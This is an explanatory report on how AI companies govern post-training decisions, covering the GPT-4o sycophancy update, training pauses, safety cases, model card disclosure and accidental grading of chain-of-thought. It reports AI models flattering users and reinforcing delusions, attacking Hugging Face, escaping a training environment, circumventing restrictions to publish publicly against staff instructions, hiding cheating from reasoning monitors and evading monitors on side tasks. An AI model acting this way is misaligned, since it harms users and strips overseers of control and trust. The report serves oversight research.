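Users could have learned very little of this from the release notes, which OpenAI admitted said too little about the changes. In its April 29 post, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to short-term feedback but left out the testers' doubts, the A/B test and the absence of a sycophancy evaluation. It disclosed those on May 2, along with the new reward signal and its effect on the primary one. The names HH and GG, the handful of finalists, the daily return rate, the Slack channel and the reason for choosing GG became public only when employees talked to reporters.

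In July 2025, Georgetown Law published open questions about who had authorized the release, what score an update needed for deployment, and how this one had performed on OpenAI's internal safety measures. The November investigation did not answer any of them.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

The table sets the main promises from the two posts against the public evidence.

| Promise | Evidence |
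|---|---|
| Add sycophancy evaluations to launch review | Published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Block launches over behavior such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good | No clear public example |
| Give spot checks more weight in the final decision | Outsiders cannot check |
| Sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first | No clear public evidence |
| Improve evaluations and A/B tests | New tests in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance |
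| Explain even subtle updates and their known limitations | A safety report on the update of October 3, 2025, published on October 27 |
| Let users choose among personalities | Available by October 2025 |

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the same grader supplied the reward and produced these results. If so, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well with that grader rather than becoming less sycophantic.

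Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Wong replied that OpenAI had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update, and that answers falling short of the behavior it wanted dropped by 65 to 80 percent.

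There is much less evidence about the decision process, and the commercial pressure behind HH has continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on them. OpenAI had never said it would stop training on feedback, so this didn't break a promise. A company that measures sycophancy can use such signals more safely than one that doesn't, but the outcome depends heavily on how good the measurement is.

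OpenAI struggled to withdraw GPT-4o itself. It tried to retire the model when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying users after a backlash. Some users credited the model with keeping them alive. OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026, citing dwindling traffic. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that company officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

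By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing. In October 2026 eight states also sued. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and then reinforced their delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for young people that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect".

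These are allegations, but legal action may provide the missing evidence. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026), the subpoena demands documents on sycophancy, strategies for keeping users, and internal policies. Depending on how far back they go, those documents could include messages from the Slack channel and records of the decision to approve HH.

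## Who holds the decision inside AI companies

The public doesn't know who approved the GPT-4o update, and the leading companies publish even less about choices made earlier in training, such as the value of β or the length of a run. Their written policies mostly specify who at the top of the organization must approve safeguards or a launch. Engineers probably choose most of these settings, but outsiders have to infer this.

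### Training teams and product heads

Teams that build open models often explain their settings in their papers. The Tmax team set β to zero after running its own experiments, and Olmo 3's developers chose which checkpoint to release. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, engineers probably set β and watch the training curves, since a run needs daily attention that an executive would hardly have time to give. But it isn't publicly known who at these companies is allowed to change β during a major run, or whether a second person has to agree.

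The post-training lead is in charge of the whole recipe, and so presumably decides how to combine different researchers' changes and how to weight the reward signals. Nick Turley, the product head, oversaw the GPT-4o update, but the New York Times did not report who chose the tests used to narrow down the candidate versions.

Each group that chooses among versions of a model can pick only from those the previous group passes on. If engineers cut 30 versions to 5 using tests of intelligence, and the frankest version is not among the 5, the product head cannot pick it. The person who designs the first cut can therefore strongly influence the release without formal authority over it.

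### Safety staff, executives and the board

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards but has no veto. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

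*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post on the blog aidatumpoint, reports that by July 2026 OpenAI had merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, a vice president who reported to chief research officer Mark Chen. In August, OpenAI disputed a report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If both accounts are right, Jain probably works under Glaese and Chen, whose organization also trains the models.

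Safety staff who work inside the research organization can hear about a planned run early, when the rewards are still easy to change. But someone who objects to a run may work for the person who wants it finished.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company. Nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 but not the company's. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general cover decisions such as how quickly to resume training after a security incident. If the group is right, the nonprofit has authority over at least one decision about training. There is no public sign that directors have reviewed anything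 as specific as a stopping point or a value of β.

### What the company frameworks decide

The nonprofit evaluator METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that policies for the most capable models set conditions for halting development or deployment when a company's safeguards are not good enough. The table compares the 2025 policies of three companies. Its entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw on *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong.

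| Company | Who reviews or decides | Provision closest to optimization pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees | Safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical capability threshold |
| Anthropic | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A case that the company has reduced risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
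| Google DeepMind | One or more internal councils approve a response plan | A response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind's policy lists three councils that might approve a plan, but joins them with "and/or", so a reader can't tell which would make the final decision.

All three policies govern whether a company may continue developing a model or release it. None sets a maximum number of training steps, a minimum β or a limit on how many candidates a team may compare. Anthropic's requirement comes closest to setting such a limit, because training too hard on a flawed reward is one way a model could acquire misaligned goals. But the company could meet it with evidence about the finished model, without justifying the length of the run.

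The thresholds also measure dangerous capabilities, which are different from over-optimization. A model crosses OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold by becoming good at hacking, which could happen through longer training on a perfectly accurate reward. GPT-4o's flattery would not have crossed any such threshold.

A capability rule can still end or delay a run, but then the stopping point depends on when the company finds the dangerous ability. For example, if a model's answers are best at step 600 but the company learns from an evaluation at step 1,000 that the model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold, it stops 400 steps too late for quality. If the company finds nothing in the evaluation, the team has no reason under the policy to stop.

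The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies to models that OpenAI has released externally and, in some cases, to models used internally, where the concern is that they could get around human oversight. An undeployed checkpoint seems to fall outside it, even though the team may already have made most of the optimization decisions.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

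OpenAI stopped parts of its training several times in 2026. In July, models it was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The attack involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unfinished model. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

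On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

A second broad pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. In its incident report, OpenAI linked the pause to an internal research model that had escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

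| When | What OpenAI stopped | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Research runs whose models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Security |
| Two weeks, by August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Securing research environments and extending monitoring |
| On hold as of August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Testing safeguards and gathering evidence of alignment |
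| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model's escape from its training environment |

These pauses were responses to security and misalignment concerns, not to a measured over-optimization peak. OpenAI came closest to reporting such a peak when it listed reward hacking among the behaviors that would become more dangerous as models improved, and described work on better reward models.

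Pausing a training run does not by itself reduce optimization pressure. If a team halts a planned 2,000-step run at step 900 for two weeks and then finishes it, the model still receives 2,000 updates. The result changes only if the team alters the rewards, settings or planned length before resuming.

The hold on the largest run was closer to an optimization decision. OpenAI was withholding a very large amount of training until it had more evidence from smaller runs. But it published no standard for how much evidence would be enough, and small runs can miss over-optimization that starts later in training. For example, a 500-step trial won't reveal over-optimization that would begin only after 3,000 steps.

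The *Preparedness Framework* required only part of this. It calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity. But the August post described a need to go beyond the framework, so executives seem to have used their own judgment as well.

It isn't clear which OpenAI executives made the decision. The August post lists only the company as its author. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the changes to reporters, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Glaese on requirements that "vary with the level of risk that we see". This suggests that research leaders played a large part, but they may have been explaining a decision that others made.

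Outsiders also had trouble checking OpenAI's reasons for the August pause. 刘 (2026), in the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes readers who asked how anyone outside the company could verify that the safety work was finished. Some wondered whether laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. The attack on Hugging Face makes OpenAI's explanation believable, but a pause for safety would look much like a pause to rescue a poor run from outside the company.

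### A safety case before training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines that deal more directly with training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers "should be required" to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

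卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a procedure in which staff prepare a case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before a run starts or continues. Someone else then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to answer the report.

The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. This is a large change from the 2025 framework, under which safety advisers made recommendations that executives could reject.

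Suppose three reviewers judge training runs independently, and any one of them can veto a run. If each objects to 70 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe ones, together they block about 97 percent of unsafe runs but also about 27 percent of safe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe runs that go ahead | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |

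Vetoes make sense if an unsafe run is much worse than a delay. The protection would be weaker than it appears in the table, because the reviewers read the same safety case and may share the same blind spots. The head of safety may also find it awkward to object if they report to a research vice president who is also a reviewer. The dissenting report should help with any shared blind spots by giving the reviewers a second analysis.

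The guidelines also make the senior leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to take the case seriously, but it could also tempt them to understate problems, so it matters that people outside the training team can check their account. Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.

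Even after approval, the company should have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could undermine the case for them. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI had already adopted a related rule in August, under which the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. Staff on duty can therefore stop a run that senior leaders have approved.

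OpenAI described no comparable trigger for over-optimization. If flattery rose or scores on a held-out test fell, the training team would presumably still decide what to do, and it could choose to continue training.

The alignment part of the safety case covers some of the choices that shape optimization, including reviewing the training data, adjusting the graders and repairing tasks that a model could exploit for high scores. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a source of training data or as a grader. Tracing would let OpenAI find the affected training and try to undo the damage if, for example, a flattering model had graded the next model's answers.

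Published accounts of the guidelines don't mention a limit on β, the number of steps or the distance from the reference model, but a reviewer could still ask for one. An argument that a run is safe for 1,000 steps may not hold for 5,000, so a good safety case would have to state the planned length. The requirement to justify continuing a run, as well as starting it, would let reviewers reconsider that plan.

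OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The guidelines state that three or more senior people should have a veto, but don't show whether anyone has used it.

### Reviews between training and release

OpenAI extended the process beyond training with *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the same three stages.

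The review before internal deployment is a sensible addition, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had to withdraw a long-running model from its staff after it acted in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access.

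The reviews happen after a team has chosen which version to submit. If the team trained 20 versions and submits one, a reviewer who sees only that one can judge whether it is safe enough, but not whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better or how much luck the selection involved. Repeated submissions would also make the review less reliable, just as repeatedly selecting models on an alignment test makes the test less reliable.

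Together, the September guidelines and the November reviews put senior approval at the start of a run and at its end. The choices in between, including whether to lower β halfway through or train for another 300 steps, probably remain with the training team unless they would invalidate the safety case. (In the same month OpenAI also announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brings in outside evaluators.)

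### Commercial pressure and the people closest to the run

There are good reasons to leave detailed settings to the people who run the training. They can read the model's answers as training proceeds, and they know the reward scale, which is needed to interpret a value such as β = 0.05. An executive committee that had to approve each change would be slow and usually have to trust the engineers anyway.

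Stopping at exactly the right point often matters less than it seems. Gao and colleagues' curves are fairly flat near the peak, so a competent engineer who misses it slightly does little harm. The larger danger is that a team trusts a bad reward model throughout the run, and an executive isn't immune to that mistake just by being senior.

Staff who work closely with models also tend to notice problems early. The employees who found HH too flattering were right, and OpenAI discovered its long-running model's bad behavior through internal use. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". But the letter argues for safety researchers' freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts, and doesn't propose that the team running a training job should approve it alone.

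OpenAI had fired the three the week before they wrote the letter. Wang had co-led the program that produced safety cases. The company defended the dismissals by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three say they followed the company's norms and deny leaking information to the press. Whoever is right about their conduct, their warning that colleagues had become afraid to speak matters for the new procedure, because a dissenting report is of little use if its author thinks a strong one could end their career.

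Engineers who have spent months on a training recipe will want it to succeed, and they often choose the evaluation used to judge whether it has. This is an inference from ordinary incentives, not a documented account of any particular team.

The pressure from executives to release models quickly is better documented. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their tests, two employees warned top executives that security was inadequate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. In a memo quoted by aidatumpoint, Chen also acknowledged that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter.

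OpenAI paused training in August even though it had commercial reasons to hurry. 刘 reports that the company's revenue rose 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed, partly because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had passed $11.5 billion. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes pause training despite commercial pressure. However, Altman said that the pause would affect later releases and that he still expected new models soon, so it was an easier test than a pause that delayed the next product.

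In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition has benefits, too: it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also propose shared safety standards. A company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals, and OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

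The proposal would have companies show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed capability thresholds. One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help companies compare their models' general ability, but it would be a poor guide to whether post-training has made a model too flattering. Shared standards like these could reduce the pressure to skip a safety review while leaving each company to decide how hard to optimize for what its users like.

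It is probably best for the training team to choose the settings and for someone who doesn't depend on the run's success to have the power to stop it. OpenAI's September guidelines partly follow this division. They would follow it more closely if a fall in held-out quality could trigger a review, as a security alert can, and if the head of safety did not work for the organization whose runs she reviews.

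### When AI agents choose training settings

Humans may not make every training decision. During an internal evaluation, the long-running OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It devised PowerCool, a new schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each parameter update is. PowerCool reduces the learning rate toward the end of training according to a power law. OpenAI reports that it led to a significant improvement.

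Other contestants used the method in a series of record submissions that cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made one of these submissions when the company Prime Intellect evaluated it on the same task. Opus found, adopted and credited the OpenAI model's published method. AI agents can therefore invent training settings and pass them on to other agents, at least on a small problem with a clear score.

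A learning-rate schedule affects how far a model moves with each step, but it is not one of the three main optimization decisions. The contest is also much easier to judge than alignment training, because the only question is whether a method reaches the target in fewer steps. A model that chose β for a chatbot would have to rely on a proxy for what people want. An agent that searched hundreds of settings for the highest score could over-optimize that proxy much faster than an engineer who tried five.

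The same episode is a reason to limit such an agent's authority. Staff had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It instead followed the contest's instructions to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have prevented this.

OpenAI's safety-case guidelines suggest a more direct role for agents in major runs. They reportedly call for agents to find and repair reinforcement learning tasks that invite reward hacking. Repairing a task can change which answers receive a reward, which may affect the final model more than a small change in β would. If the agent shares a blind spot with the model in training, it may leave the most important flaw in place.

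There is no public evidence that an AI agent has set β, ended a run or chosen the released checkpoint for a leading commercial model. Agents could still have considerable influence without that authority. Suppose an engineer approves 50 repairs suggested by an agent after reading only 5 of them closely. The engineer is formally responsible for all 50 but has in practice decided on only a few.

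## What model cards and technical reports disclose

Outsiders learn how a company trained a model mainly from the documents it publishes with the release. These can run to more than 200 pages, but most of those pages cover how the finished model behaves in tests, and the documents give very little information about why its developers stopped training when they did.

### What the first model cards asked for

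In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, its data, and its accuracy for different groups of people. They wanted accuracy reported by group because high average accuracy can hide a high error rate for one group. They had simpler models in mind than the ones that now go through alignment training, and their examples were a system that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

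The proposal called for information about training algorithms and parameters, which could include a setting such as β. It also called for the decision threshold, the score above which the system labels a comment toxic, and the reason for choosing it. A low threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones, so setting it, much like choosing when to stop training, requires judging which errors are worse. But the proposal did not call for developers to disclose why training ended, how many versions they had compared, or who approved the release.

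This gap was smaller in 2019 than it is now. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to count than those of a smile detector, which anyone can check against labeled photographs. The score that guided the chatbot's training may also share a bias with the tests in its model card.

Developers do not always publish a card when they release a model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google has since published cards frequently, and Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 16 Gemini cards with 2026 dates, including one for Gemini 4 Argon updated on October 13. The index gives only one date per card, often that of the latest update, so readers cannot use it to check whether a card was published with its model.

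### What the newest documents contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, came out on September 1. Its section on training fits on a page and is mostly about data collection. Anthropic describes post-training in a single sentence, writing that the model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align its behavior with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how the model should behave.

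*Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the June release of Claude Mythos 5, listed the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic released version 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "no meaningful differences" between the new version's training summary and earlier ones.

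Anthropic discloses more about its use of snapshots. It writes that it generally evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, then judges the model's risk from the "production release candidate" and the trend leading up to it. It does not say how many snapshots it evaluated or how it chose one as the candidate.

It can also be unclear which version a score belongs to. In its summary of findings, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the risk section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it says that several scores on biological and chemical tasks came from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. Using that version was sensible, since the aim was to measure the model's capabilities. But a reader who saw only the first statement would attribute those scores to the wrong version.

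xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives more detail about method, at least for refusals. xAI first trained the model to imitate examples that reason about its refusal policy. It then used reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests to "improve the refusal boundary". The boundary depends heavily on the mix of requests and on how the reward weighs a wrongful refusal against a harmful answer. xAI gives neither in its description, so an outsider cannot tell which mistake the company was more willing to accept.

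Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names the kinds of data used in post-training and mentions reinforcement learning. Google wrote that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers back to it for several topics, which avoids repetition but makes it harder to see what the company changed between the two models.

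In part of the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI discusses how its evaluations relate to training, what they show about generalization, and how they are limited when a model can tell it is being tested. This helps in judging the scores, since a test is weaker evidence when it resembles the training tasks.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for a voluntary international reporting scheme, lists "model developers, product teams, risk reviewers" as examples of the people who review test results. It does not explain which of them decides if they disagree. OpenAI also writes that it evaluates models at "multiple checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", but the checkpoints it describes are stages such as development and deployment, not saved copies of a model. The report mentions that outside testers of GPT-4o had access to "various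 snapshots" over several months.

The table compares these documents with four technical papers. The marks in the first four rows cover what each company wrote about training and, for Anthropic and OpenAI, about reviewing risks.

| Document | Date | KL coefficient | Run length | Stopping rule | Number of candidates | Basis of selection | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly stated | Absent | Absent |
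| xAI, Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, report to the G7 scheme | April 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated |
| *Olmo 3* | 2025 | Stated (no penalty) | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent |
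| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Stated | Absent |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent |

The two oldest rows, from Meta and OpenAI, both companies with commercial interests in AI, include details about stopping and model selection that the first four rows lack. Meta reported that its reinforcement learning runs for Llama 2 lasted between 200 and 400 iterations and that it decided when to stop by testing on separate prompts. In each round, it used its latest reward models to compare several variants, then had human raters check the major versions. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they chose their supervised fine-tuning model by its reward model score on a validation set.

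The last column is nearly empty for open developers too. Their papers have long author lists, but these don't identify who ended a run or chose the checkpoint. Readers can often find out how hard a team optimized an open model, but they usually can't find out who made that decision for either open or closed models.

The Olmo team partly makes up for this by releasing intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. Outsiders who doubt the team's choice can test the alternatives, which gives them better evidence than a written explanation would.

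### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on this kind of openness since 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a particular fact, and a company earns one point for disclosing it adequately.

The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had also revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these five companies avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from leading.

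A developer could score well on the index without disclosing when it decided to stop optimizing. In the first edition, the indicators closest to post-training covered whether a developer disclosed all the stages of building its model and the learning objective of each stage. A company could satisfy both by writing that it fine-tuned the model on human examples and then used reinforcement learning to maximize a reward model's score, with a penalty for drift, a description that would fit a run of 200 steps as well as one of 20,000.

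The index is still useful for its intended purpose of measuring openness across a company's whole operation, from data and computing to use of the finished model. It was not designed to show whether a developer trained against a flawed reward for too long.

### Whether the reward covered the model's reasoning

Whether to base the reward on a model's reasoning has received much more public attention than the choice of β or the number of candidates. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers and researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. This generally works only if the reward depends on the answer and not the reasoning.

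Suppose a model can try to solve a programming problem honestly, which works 30 percent of the time, or cheat, which always passes the tests. Passing earns 1 point, but a grader that reads the model's reasoning subtracts 0.8 points if the model writes that it is cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward if the grader sees only the answer | Average reward if it also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
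| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training with the first grader encourages cheating but gives the model no reason to hide it, so anyone who reads the reasoning can spot the problem. The second grader penalizes reasoning about cheating, so the model earns the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports an experiment in which a model penalized for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks learned to conceal its intent while continuing to cheat.

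Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which this separation failed. The largest is the error that gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

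Giving a grader the model's reasoning doesn't always put training pressure on that reasoning. A checker that compares only the final number with the correct one gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains. But Anthropic acknowledges that in some cases preference models, which score the quality of an answer, also received the reasoning. A preference model could easily give a higher score for reasoning that sounds careful or well-intentioned, so some of the 8 percent probably influenced how the model reasons.

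Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two more cases. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01 percent of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid exposing it.

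In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how AI graders had access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood had good reasons for its praise, since OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down their bad intentions. Even so, informed outsiders had taken OpenAI's clean record as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

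The share of episodes is a rough guide to how much damage such an error does. Pressure late in training may affect the released model more than the same amount early on. Effects can also pass from one model to the next, and a percentage calculated for one model doesn't include them. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

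Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into writing than OpenAI's do, and that these accidents explain only a small part of the difference. He suspects that the models don't separate reasoning from answers very sharply, so rewarding well-behaved answers also changes the reasoning. If he is right, a company could report zero exposure and still have a model whose reasoning leaves out important things.

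The tests Anthropic reports are partly reassuring. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it solved them just as well, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording. A model that left its intentions out of its reasoning would also pass this test. In another test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 percent of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know whether the training error contributed to the increase. It does not treat reasoning as a generally reliable way to detect harmful intent, and Redwood agrees that the company's safety argument relies on it very little.

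Later models seem harder to monitor. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. This is probably good news, but because Astra is harder to monitor, some of its misbehavior may have gone undetected.

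xAI's card illustrates how a gap in disclosure affects what a reader can conclude. The company trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, so the model's reasoning on that subject partly reflects what xAI taught it to write. In describing the reinforcement learning that followed, xAI does not specify whether the reward covered the reasoning or only the answer. One more sentence would have settled it.

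### How easily a company could catch the error

Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, a sample of that size has a more than 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. It would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching the smaller error, which occurred at a rate of 0.01 percent. A 95 percent chance of finding that error would take about 30,000 examples.

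Software could test whether the reward code uses a model's reasoning by changing the reasoning in a recorded episode, leaving everything else alone, and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the code must be using the reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

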